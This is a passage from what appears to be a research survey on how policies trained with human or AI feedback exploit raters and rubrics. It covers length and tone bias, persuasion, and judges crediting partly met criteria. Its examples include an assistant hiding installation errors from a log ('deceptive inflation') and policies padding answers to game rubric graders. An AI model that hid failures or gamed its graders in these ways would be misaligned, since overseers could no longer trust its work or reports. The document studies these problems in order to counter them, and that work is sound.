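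Limiting selection and limiting output length also differ in what the rater sees. A system that picks one of 1,024 essays uses 10 bits of selection, but the rater still reads a whole essay. A system that can only output 10 bits shows the rater about two letters. Choosing among essays is safe if persuasive falsehoods are rare in the base distribution, while a short output is safe if every possible message is harmless. If the system can only choose from a list of harmless messages, it may not need a limit on selection as well. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle, for example, optimizes freely within its list.

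Christiano's complexity measure connects the two limits. He also applies it to distributions of queries. A distribution's complexity is the logarithm of the largest factor by which it makes any query more likely than the benign process does. A quantilizer that samples from the benign process caps this factor at 1/q. If all attacks together have a probability of one in 10^12 under that process, selection by a factor of 10^8, or about 27 bits, can raise the chance of an attack to at most one in 10,000. At 40 bits, the factor exceeds 10^12, so the cap no longer rules out an attack every time.

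## Do limits on length, style and interaction make raters harder to persuade?

A chatbot limited to 27 bits per answer would be of little use, so raters will usually have to read ordinary prose. A milder defence limits only the features that sway people, such as length, formatting, the number of claims or the chance to reply to objections. None of the experiments below compared policies trained against human raters with and without such a limit. They measured what sways leaderboard voters, people discussing politics and people checking mathematics, so they are only indirect evidence about raters.

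### Separating length from content

Suppose voters compare models A and B 100 times, and B usually writes more:

| Length of B's answer | Votes | Wins for B |
|---|---|---|
| Longer than A's | 90 | 54 (60%) |
| Same as A's | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| All | 100 | 58 (58%) |

B leads overall but loses when the answers are equally long. Its odds of winning are 4 to 6 at equal length and 6 to 4 when it writes more, so writing more multiplies its odds by 2.25. A logistic regression estimates both effects together:

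log-odds that B wins = (strength of B − strength of A) + γ × (length difference)

If the length difference is 1 when B writes more and 0 otherwise, B's strength minus A's is −0.41 and γ is 0.81. Setting the length difference to zero gives B a 40% win rate, so A is ahead.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied this idea to a then-popular benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. Telling the baseline model to be concise cut its win rate against its own standard answers from 50% to 22.9%, and telling it to give as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%. After the correction for length, the two figures were 41.9% and 51.6%.

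The correction also raised the correlation between the benchmark's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This suggests that the judge model had overvalued length more than people do, but it provides little evidence about the quality of the answers, because Chatbot Arena's human voters may favour long answers too. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that judge models' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

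Developers can also exploit the correction by cutting off a model's answers to questions it handles badly. The model's failures would then all be short, so the regression would attribute them to length, and removing the length effect would raise the model's score. Dubois and colleagues guarded against this by penalizing large length effects when they fitted the regression.

AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model, which only works if the model has given both long and short answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the benchmark doesn't check this. If one model's answers were always longer than another's, no one could tell from the votes alone whether it won on content or on length.

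### Human votes and Llama 4 Maverick

Chatbot Arena's organizers applied the same method to human votes in August 2024. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) added an answer's length and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages to the regression behind the rankings. For each feature, the difference between two answers was divided by their total, so 40 tokens against 20 counts for more than 520 against 500. Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.

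Li and colleagues warn that length and quality may be correlated, for example when an answer explains its reasoning. An answer about lisinopril that includes a warning about the patient's kidneys is longer than one that only gives a dose. If voters prefer the longer answer because of the warning, the regression may still attribute some of that preference to length and underrate the better answer. Li and colleagues hoped to run randomized trials to separate the effects of length and quality.

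The release of Llama 4 in April 2025 showed how far tuning a model for voters can move it up the ranking. Meta advertised that an experimental chat version of the Maverick model had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena, which put it in second place. This was not the version Meta released. *Initial impressions of Llama 4* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a statement in which the Arena's organizers said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The organizers also published more than 2,000 of its head-to-head comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons.

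The released version ranked much lower on the same leaderboard. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it placed below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and quotes a social media post putting it 32nd, whereas the experimental version had been second. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks the released version 15th of 101 models at its release on an index of benchmark results, but the two lists cover different models, so these positions are only roughly comparable. Votes alone can't show how much of the drop from second to 32nd came from style, because the experimental version may also have differed in substance.

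### Does correcting the scores change training?

Correcting a leaderboard for length doesn't change the votes, so a reward model trained on them will still learn that longer answers win, and the policy will still learn to write them. The correction can influence training indirectly, because developers tune their models to rank well. Dubois and colleagues found that open models trained with human feedback lost the most places after the length correction. They considered this consistent with developers having exploited the benchmark's bias toward longer answers.

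To change training directly, a developer could include length as a variable when fitting the reward model, then leave out its effect when scoring the policy's answers. Padding would then not raise the reward on average, but the content of the extra words could still mislead the rater. In the example above, the correction divides the odds by 2.25 for any longer answer. If a paragraph citing an invented guideline multiplies the odds by 5, it still more than doubles them after the correction.

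A hard limit on length would keep that paragraph from the rater, but the policy might also leave out the warning about kidneys to fit the limit.

### How many claims, and how much conversation

Long answers also leave room for more claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much claims and conversation affect persuasion. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after. Most participants talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and the researchers compared their final opinions with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

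The researchers randomly assigned one of eight persuasion strategies to each conversation. The most effective strategy, telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The researchers did not randomize the number of claims, so we can't use this figure to predict how much a limit on claims would reduce persuasion.

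The same instruction made the models less accurate:

| Model | Accurate claims, other strategies | Accurate claims, facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

With this instruction, GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 without it. At the accuracy rates in the table, that is roughly ten false claims instead of two. But the falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive. A long list of claims might therefore keep much of its persuasive effect even if false claims are penalized.

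Hackenburg and colleagues also tested best-of-n on people. For open models, a reward model chose the most persuasive of 12 possible replies at each turn. This increased the effect on opinions by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. In two experiments with commercial models, one with 12 possible replies per turn and the other with 20, selection increased the effect on opinions by only about 0.6 points on average.

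Conversation was also more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message, by 2.9 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) for GPT-4.5. But the conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, so participants also read more. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of answering people's objections from the effect of giving them more material. Interaction may be a greater risk now, since *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI can outdo even elite debaters.

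These results apply only partly to rating. The participants gave opinions on questions without a known answer, and nobody paid them for being right. Someone who changes their mind after reading good evidence hasn't made a mistake, so a ten-point shift in opinion doesn't correspond to any particular false positive rate.

The time needed to check claims does constrain raters too. A rater with five minutes can spend a minute on each of five claims, but only 12 seconds on each of 25. Invented statistics that sounded authoritative likewise swayed the human raters in the study by Wen and colleagues. Capping the number of claims would give raters more time for each one, though the policy would still determine which claims are made.

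Banning conversation would stop the policy from answering a rater's doubts with new arguments, but it would also stop the rater from asking questions such as whether a drug's dose depends on kidney function. A compromise would let raters ask questions but restrict the replies, for example to a passage from the drug's official label.

### Making answers easier to check

Instead of banning particular features, a developer can train the policy to write answers that a weaker reader can check. In the experiments by Kirchner and colleagues, a small judge model played the weaker reader while the policy learned to solve grade-school mathematics problems. They wanted the judge to meet two conditions:

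- **Completeness:** the judge accepts the helpful policy's solutions, and those solutions are correct.
- **Soundness:** the judge rejects every wrong solution that any policy of the same kind can produce.

Soundness requires that the judge never accept a wrong solution, even from a policy trying to deceive it. Kirchner and colleagues could test this only approximately, by training new "sneaky" policies to attack the judge. With each round of training, these policies needed more steps to find a wrong solution that convinced the judge.

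In the main human study, 75 people judged solutions for up to four hours, with 45 seconds for each. Their pay did not depend on accuracy, and they got no feedback on their judgments. When trained only for correctness, the policy came to solve each problem in several ways, and its text later became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-verifier games improve legibility*, people made nearly twice as many errors on such solutions as on less optimized ones. When the policy was also trained to convince the small judge, its solutions were about as easy to check as before training, and more of them were correct.

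The finding that people became worse at spotting sneaky solutions is less certain. It comes from an earlier pilot with ten people, who saw solutions from the early rounds first and those from later rounds over the following month. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results. Learning should have made people better, but fatigue could have caused the decline even if the solutions had not changed.

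The method also depends on knowing the right answers during training. In one variant, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the policy only for convincing the judge, as ordinary training on approval does, and retrained the judge on correct and incorrect solutions after each round. The judge became harder to fool, but people's accuracy did not change significantly. This evidence is weak because it comes from the same flawed pilot, but it gives no reason to expect that training a policy to convince a weak judge is enough to protect people.

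The judge's size also mattered. Training worked with a judge that had a thousandth of the policy's computing power, but became unstable with one that had a ten-thousandth. When the judge was as large as the policy, it did not become harder to fool, and the policy's solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small judge may be unable to check the work at all, and that a policy can more easily predict the mistakes of a judge similar to itself.

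They also suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could rewrite the solution for readers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* develops this idea by training a solver for correctness, then a "translator" to turn the solver's work into a form that a weaker system can check. This is meant to avoid the accuracy lost when one model had to do both. But a readable translation of an answer to a medical question could still leave out the most important fact.

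### When the rater sees too little

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when raters see only part of what an AI system did. In their example, an assistant installs software and the rater reads the log. The assistant can discard error messages before they reach the log. If the log contains no error, the rater can't tell whether the assistant left the computer alone or hid a failed installation. The values in this table are invented to illustrate the problem:

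| What happened | True value | Value the rater infers from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Installation failed, error shown | −5 | −5 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | −5 | −1 |
| Installation succeeded, short log | 5 | 2 |
| Installation succeeded, padded log | 4 | 4 |

Training on this rater's verdicts would favour hiding the error and padding the log. The rater overvalues the outcome with the hidden error by 4 and undervalues the one with the short log by 3. Lang and colleagues call these amounts the *overestimation error* and the *underestimation error*.

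On average, the rater's estimate minus the true value equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. If training on the rater's verdicts prefers a policy with a lower true value than the best policy, the rater's estimate for it must be at least as high. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore larger, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both. Lang and colleagues call behaviour that looks better by increasing overestimation *deceptive inflation*. They use *overjustification* for behaviour that reduces underestimation but lowers the true value, such as padding the log.

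Making the rater more suspicious helps with only part of the problem. If the rater assumes that every log without an error conceals a failure, hiding errors no longer benefits the assistant. But an assistant that did good work then has more reason to pad its log to prove it.

The rater in this model chooses according to a reasonable estimate based on the log. The model assumes that what the rater sees depends only on what happened, not on anything the assistant says about it. The rater still ends up with a false belief even though the assistant never makes an argument, so preventing a policy from arguing doesn't prevent it from deceiving.

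A developer should distinguish limits on the policy's output from limits on the evidence the rater may consult. For the lisinopril question, the developer might limit the policy's answer to a dose while giving the rater the patient's record and the drug's official label. This removes the policy's arguments but leaves the evidence needed to catch the mistake. By contrast, the reward model used on QuALITY in the study by Wen and colleagues received the policy's arguments without the story they were about.

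Removing the policy's explanation may not make raters much less accurate. Zhu and colleagues found that students judged mathematics answers about as accurately without the worked solution as with it, although they tested only 19 students. Choosing which evidence to show raters is harder, because someone other than the policy has to decide what is relevant to each question, and the developer may not know when the question is unfamiliar. If the policy chooses, it can leave out the kidney test, just as the assistant left out the error message.

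Lang and colleagues also consider correcting for what the rater can't see. If developers know what a rater will believe after each possible observation, they can sometimes infer the true values from the rater's choices. In other cases, several sets of values fit the same choices, and picking the wrong set can lead to arbitrarily bad behaviour. Small experiments showed that the correction can help, but it requires an accurate model of the rater's beliefs.

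### Does closing one channel open another?

The organizers of Chatbot Arena found that tone still mattered after they corrected for length and formatting. Their *Sentiment Control* added each answer's emoji count and its tone, as classified by a language model, to the regression. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. With these corrections, the experimental Maverick model and Grok-3 dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

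This shows that correcting for length left another way to win votes, but not that the correction pushed developers towards it. The experimental Maverick used emoticons in long, heavily formatted answers, so it had not swapped length and formatting for emoticons. Arena also acknowledges that a positive tone may go with better answers.

Whether exploitation moves depends partly on how the developer sets the strength of training. Suppose half of a model's base outputs are long and half sound confident, independently of each other. The reward model adds 0.4 for length and 0.2 for confidence. The e^(r/β) formula for training with a KL penalty then gives the following results:

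| Training | Long answers | Confident answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Both features rewarded, β = 0.2 | 88% | 73% |
| Reward for length removed, β = 0.2 | 50% | 73% |
| Reward for length removed, same total KL divergence as with both | 50% | 93% |

If the developer keeps β fixed, removing the reward for length does not make confident answers more common. But if the developer keeps training until the policy is as far from the base distribution as it was with the length reward, the policy shifts only toward confident answers. A developer who closes one channel should therefore measure the others again and not treat the apparent safety gain as a reason to train harder.

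In Wei and colleagues' courtroom experiment, the penalty reduced both coercion and distortion of the facts. The policy therefore did not simply replace one with the other, at least among the tactics that the judge model could detect.

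## Does judging criterion by criterion protect raters from a misleading overall impression?

Answers still won votes for their tone on Chatbot Arena after its organizers corrected for length and formatting, and a developer can't remove tone from prose. Another defence is to change the question raters are asked. For two answers about lisinopril, the rater says whether each one mentions kidney function, whether it gives a source, and so on, instead of choosing the better answer. Psychologists have studied this kind of separate rating for a century, and their results are not encouraging.

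### The halo effect

The psychologist Thorndike (1920) observed that people who rate others tend to form a general opinion of the person and let it influence their judgment of each separate quality. He compared this general opinion to a halo. It affected army superiors' ratings of officers for physical qualities, intelligence, leadership and character, even though their instructions "very emphatically required" them to judge each quality independently. According to the textbook *Procedures in employment psychology*, Thorndike reported that one judge's intelligence ratings of 137 aviation cadets correlated at 0.51 with his ratings for physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character.

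High correlations between supposedly different qualities are the usual sign of a halo, as Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) note in their account of the early research. But good qualities may really go together, so a high correlation doesn't prove that a rater is wrong. Johnson and Vidulich separated the two explanations in a 1956 experiment by changing only the order of the ratings. In one condition, people rated everyone on a single trait each day, and in the other, they rated one person on every trait each day. The halo was significantly weaker with one trait a day, so at least part of it came from the act of rating.

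A rater of AI answers could make the same mistake. If the firm answer about lisinopril impresses her, she may tick "accurate" and "complete" without checking either.

### Ways to split a verdict

Splitting the verdict into narrow questions is meant to make raters less swayed by how persuasive an answer sounds. A rater can check whether an answer mentions kidneys by looking for the word, however confident the answer sounds. Mistakes also become easier to trace. If a policy learns to satisfy "cites a guideline" with guidelines that don't exist, the developer can see which criterion failed and rewrite it.

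Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, used criterion-by-criterion judging to train DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow. They wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and kept each one short enough to understand without the others. A rater saw one rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and reported whether it had. One reward model learned to predict these reports. The team also asked raters to pick the best of several replies and trained separate reward models on their choices. Sparrow learned from both kinds of reward model, so overall impressions still influenced it.

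Feedback can also apply to part of an answer. Zeqiu Wu and others (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, combined detailed criteria with scores for individual spans of text. A rater could then mark the sentence that states the wrong dose without penalizing the rest of the answer. Other methods score each step of a model's reasoning. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, point out that scoring steps this way assumes the reasoning divides into meaningful steps.

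The most flexible method is a separate rubric for every prompt. A rubric for the lisinopril question could mention kidneys, which would make no sense in a general list of rules. But someone who knows that kidneys matter has to write it.

### What the weights decide

To train on a rubric, the developer has to turn many verdicts into one number. The simplest way is to multiply each criterion's score by a weight and add up the results. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a version that also handles faults, which get negative weights:

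reward = (total weight of the merits present + total weight of the faults avoided) / total weight of all criteria

The formula adds up the absolute values of the weights, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1. In the experiments, judge models supply the verdicts and policies learn to exploit the judges' mistakes, but the reward is calculated the same way with human raters.

Suppose seven out of ten raters prefer the firm answer about lisinopril to the careful one. The same raters then judge both answers on five criteria, and the developer considers two sets of weights:

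| Criterion | Firm answer | Careful answer | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says the dose depends on kidney function | No | Yes | 5 | 2 |
| Mentions other medications | No | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| Gives a specific dose | Yes | No | 2 | 6 |
| Is short and easy to read | Yes | No | 2 | 4 |
| Presents one dose as right for everyone | Yes | No | −4 | −2 |

With the first weights, the firm answer earns 4/16, or 0.25, and the careful answer earns 12/16, or 0.75, so the rubric reverses the overall vote. A blank answer would also earn 0.25 because it avoids the fault in the last row. With the second weights, the firm answer earns 10/16 and the careful answer earns 6/16, so the firm answer wins again even though no rater has changed a verdict.

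Under the first weights, the careful answer still wins if a rater makes one mistake in the firm answer's favour, but two mistakes can change the result. If she credits the firm answer with a kidney warning and also overlooks that it presents one dose as right for everyone, it earns 13/16. Suppose each mistake happens 10% of the time. If they are independent, both happen 1% of the time. If both come from the same good impression, they could happen together up to 10% of the time. The rubric's protection therefore depends on how well raters can keep their verdicts separate.

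### Does confidence still work on a narrow question?

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this on people recruited online. One group gave each model output an overall score from 1 to 5. Another group checked the same outputs for ten specific errors, such as repetition or false statements. Overall scores dropped most when a model refused a reasonable request and much less when it got facts wrong. This is a good argument for asking about facts separately. But a developer who weighted the criteria to reproduce the overall scores would still give factual accuracy too little weight.

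The second experiment tested whether the separate question works. Hidden instructions made the models write cautiously or assertively, and raters again checked for specific errors. The form told them to judge each error separately where possible and to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves. This table gives the share of answers with a factual error:

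| Style of the answers | Errors that raters reported | Errors that the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

In cautious answers, raters reported more than half as many errors as the researchers found, but in assertive answers they reported only about a tenth as many. The assertive answers seemed the most accurate to raters but were probably the least accurate. A policy penalized for each factual error that raters report would therefore benefit from sounding assertive, even though the raters had answered a narrow question about facts.

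The exact figures are uncertain. The researchers checked 300 answers for each type of error, or about 60 per style, so 24.6% is only about 15 answers. They also acknowledge that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased. But the raters' reports, which cover many more answers, moved in the wrong direction.

Haste may explain some of this. The raters earned 60 pence per pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, which suggests that they spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. That is too little time to look up many facts, so they may have relied on tone instead. Assertive wording had no significant effect on their verdicts about relevance, formatting or self-contradiction, which a rater can judge from the page. But it made them overlook repetition, which is also visible on the page.

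A halo effect appeared in a different test. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that the same model had written for another prompt. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though an answer to the wrong prompt is no more likely to be false.

Checking for specific errors changed how people judged the whole answer. Their overall scores afterwards followed the errors more closely than the scores of people who had only rated overall quality. The questions about specific errors may have drawn their attention to real faults. But a halo effect would produce the same pattern if raters who disliked an answer reported more errors in it.

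A developer could follow Johnson and Vidulich and have each rater judge one criterion across many answers. Sparrow's raters came close to this by considering one rule per conversation. Judging one criterion at a time might weaken the halo effect between criteria, but a rater checking whether a claim is true would still read it in its assertive wording. Restating each claim in neutral words before she sees it would remove that tone, provided the restatement keeps the meaning.

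### Lawyers with and without a rubric

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics with overall votes. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 30 legal tasks under instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision and four other respects. Fifty-one practising lawyers then judged the answers. On some tasks they scored each answer with a rubric written by legal experts, and on others they chose the better of two answers.

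| | Overall vote | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured the answer meant to be better | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time | 1.9 minutes per pair | 4.7 minutes per answer |

Guessing would give 50%, so the rubrics barely separated the levels. The better and worse answers earned the same score on roughly three-quarters of the criteria. The rubrics may have listed content that any competent answer covers and left out the depth and judgment that distinguished the best ones. Scoring both answers in a pair also took about as long as five votes.

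The votes may partly reflect length, because the answer meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of pairs. To test this, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again, with each worse answer replaced by a new version longer than the better one. The better answers' share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The longer versions may have contained more useful analysis, so the lawyers were not necessarily wrong. But if length and quality contribute separately, about two-thirds of the better answers' original advantage over chance was associated with length.

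This follow-up collected only votes, so it doesn't show whether rubric scores would have been more reliable. Padding that repeats a point shouldn't satisfy any new criterion. But a long answer that touches on everything has more chances to satisfy each criterion, so rubric scores could also favour longer answers.

The study defined each answer's quality by the instruction given to Claude, which is a weaker standard than an answer key. When GPT-5.4 compared excellent answers with good ones, it chose the excellent one only 69 times out of 100. Some of the lawyers' apparent mistakes may have been sound judgments, whichever method they used.

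Raters' accuracy also depends heavily on who writes the criteria. In *RubricBench* (2026), two people with experience of evaluating language models chose between responses to 100 prompts. They were right 92.0% of the time with rubrics written by people and 61.0% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini. This comparison shows that raters can do much worse with a bad rubric than with a good one, but it doesn't show whether they do better with a good rubric than with none.

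Judging each criterion separately doesn't guarantee that raters will agree. Hosking and colleagues' raters agreed well about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect) and less well about factual errors (0.64). The experts who disagreed widely about mental health answers were also rating a single factor. In the legal study, a lawyer's vote matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time. Agreement on rubric scores was 0.442, but on a different scale, so we can't tell from these figures which method produced more agreement.

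### Training against criterion-level raters

None of these human studies measures how well criterion-level rating resists a model trained against the raters. Hosking et al. and Yang et al. varied the answers through instructions. Training would instead favor whatever wording gets each criterion approved, which could mislead raters more than an instruction to sound assertive.

Sparrow comes closest to answering this question. Glaese and colleagues trained it on predictions of whether raters would say it had broken each rule, collected new verdicts on the improved model, and trained it again. When people then tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, they reported a violation in only 8% of conversations. But the same person who tried to elicit the violation also judged whether it had occurred, so any violation they missed counted as good behaviour. This hardly matters for a rule against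 claiming to have a body, since anyone can recognize such a claim, but it matters more when the rater needs outside knowledge. The team also trained Sparrow on overall preferences and showed raters web evidence for its factual claims, so the rules may not explain the whole result.

A direct test would compare a policy trained on criterion-by-criterion verdicts with one trained on overall votes, both stopped at the same KL divergence. Raters would judge each policy's answers using the method used to train it.

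## How do models exploit rubrics, and which repairs help?

Researchers have often trained policies to score well on rubrics, but they usually use judge models as graders because training needs more verdicts than people can give. These experiments show how policies respond to that training, but can only suggest what would happen if people checked the criteria.

### Counting undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric. The judge that checked answers against the rubrics was weak (GPT-4o-mini) in half of the runs and strong (GPT-OSS-120B) in the other half. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked some of the same answers but did not affect training.

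Every 25 training steps, the team tested the policy on 300 new questions per subject and picked out the criteria that the training judge credited this time but not at the previous test. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the judge newly credits 20 equally weighted criteria and all three members reject 8 of them, the rate is 40%.

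| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel's majority, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate during training, medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate during training, science | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the panel considered most of the new credit undeserved. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points in medicine, so the problem isn't limited to very small models.

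The exploitation rate is a share, so it can also rise because the policy has fewer real improvements left to make. In medicine, the panel's score for the policy trained against the weak judge rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 after 250 steps, then fell to 0.36. On HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote, the policy lost a quarter of its gain after step 200. By these measures, training against the weak judge stopped helping and then did some harm, but the policy still ended above its starting point.

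The panel isn't a gold standard either. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all five models with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement on which 100 is perfect. The panel members scored 79 to 81, the strong judge 80, and the weak judge 76 in medicine and 75 in science. We therefore can't assume that experts would side with the panel when it rejects a fifth of the strong judge's new credit. The team calls its rates lower bounds because all three panel members must reject a criterion, but this only holds if the three don't make the same mistakes. The experts also judged answers from older GPT-4 models, not from the trained policies.

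Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They give the policy the rubric, have it write ten answers per question, and measure how much less probable those answers are under the same policy without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without being given the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it. A developer could stop training when the gap stops shrinking. But the gap is measured on answers written to satisfy the rubric, so it can't warn of problems the rubric leaves out.

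### Three ways to pass without meeting a criterion

Across the four runs, the panel rejected 53,447 credits. GPT-5.4 described why the judge had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types. The criteria and answers below are invented to illustrate them:

| Type of failure | Share | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met | 36.0% | Mentions kidney function and other medications | Only other medications |
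| Implied but not stated | 34.6% | Advises asking a pharmacist about the dose | "Getting the dose right is important" |
| Loosely matched | 29.4% | Says weak kidneys may require a lower starting dose | "Lisinopril can affect the kidneys" |

The weak judge gave about seven times as much undeserved credit as the strong one, but the types of that credit occurred in almost the same proportions for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that checking rubrics is difficult in itself. Another possibility is that the two judges, both from OpenAI, learned similar habits.

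Fan and Yoon (2026) tested the second type directly in *MetaRubric*. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires asking where the patient lives. The policy only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit anyway. Fan and Yoon call this *vacuous credit*.

To measure it, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything the criterion asked for. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the two models gave credit to 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. For GPT-4o-mini, deleting the required content lowered the share of answers given credit by just 11 percentage points more than deleting generic statements did.

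### When the rubric is at fault

An accurate judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the original model with answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. When it judged without them, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The panel also rated both models without rubrics on a scale from 1 to 7:

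| | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The instructions for judging without a rubric directed the panel to score an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. This bias could account for some of the reversal. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24, compared with 1.02 here.

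A second team, in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), found a similar reversal in medicine after training a different model with a different judge. When two judge models compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers in 66% and 94% of pairs. But in science, one of them preferred the untrained model's answers in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%, so a judge model's overall preference doesn't reliably show which answer is better.

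Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from what the rubrics reward. They sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. *Presence-based* criteria, which reward an answer for containing something such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that check for errors or forbid something carried only 8.6%. A rubric writer can easily list what a good answer about lisinopril should mention, but can't list every false or irrelevant thing it might add.

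Over training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the presence-based criteria to 42.5%, while its score on the other criteria fell slightly. The biggest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more claims and more false claims, but the share of claims that were false didn't rise. The policy seems to have added material rather than become less accurate. These are correlations, and the team did not retrain the policy on a more balanced rubric to test the explanation.

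### Would people make the same mistakes?

Gaps in a rubric should affect human raters as much as judge models. If no criterion penalizes an irrelevant paragraph, even a careful physician who only checks the criteria will give the padded answer the same points as a judge model would.

Hurried human raters would probably also give credit for partly met criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics averaged about 26 criteria per question, so a rater who spends ten seconds on each needs more than four minutes per answer. A rater who finds the first half of a requirement may mark the whole requirement as met. Spotting loose matches should depend on expertise, because someone without medical training may not see the difference between a drug that affects the kidneys and a dose that depends on kidney function.

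Vacuous credit is harder to predict. A person checking whether an answer asks where the patient lives can look for the question, and might do better than GPT-4o-mini. But an expert who knows what the writer must have meant could fill in the missing step without noticing. Fan and Yoon's deletion test would work just as well on people, and it can be run with only edited answers, without a new training run.

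The sizes of these effects may not carry over to human raters. A judge model can read a 6,000-character answer in full every time, whereas a person with five minutes may give up and miss content that deserves credit. A policy trained on human ratings might therefore learn to make content easier to notice instead of adding more. Tone also sways people. Hosking and colleagues' raters missed most factual errors in assertive answers, so training on human ratings could produce exploits that did not appear in these experiments. A reward model used in place of human raters would add its own prediction errors.

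### Making criteria hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that missing criteria only partly explain how models exploit rubrics, and that adding up the scores for each criterion is also to blame. When scores are added, an answer that omits a kidney warning can earn the points back by advising the patient to drink water and take the pill at the same time each day.

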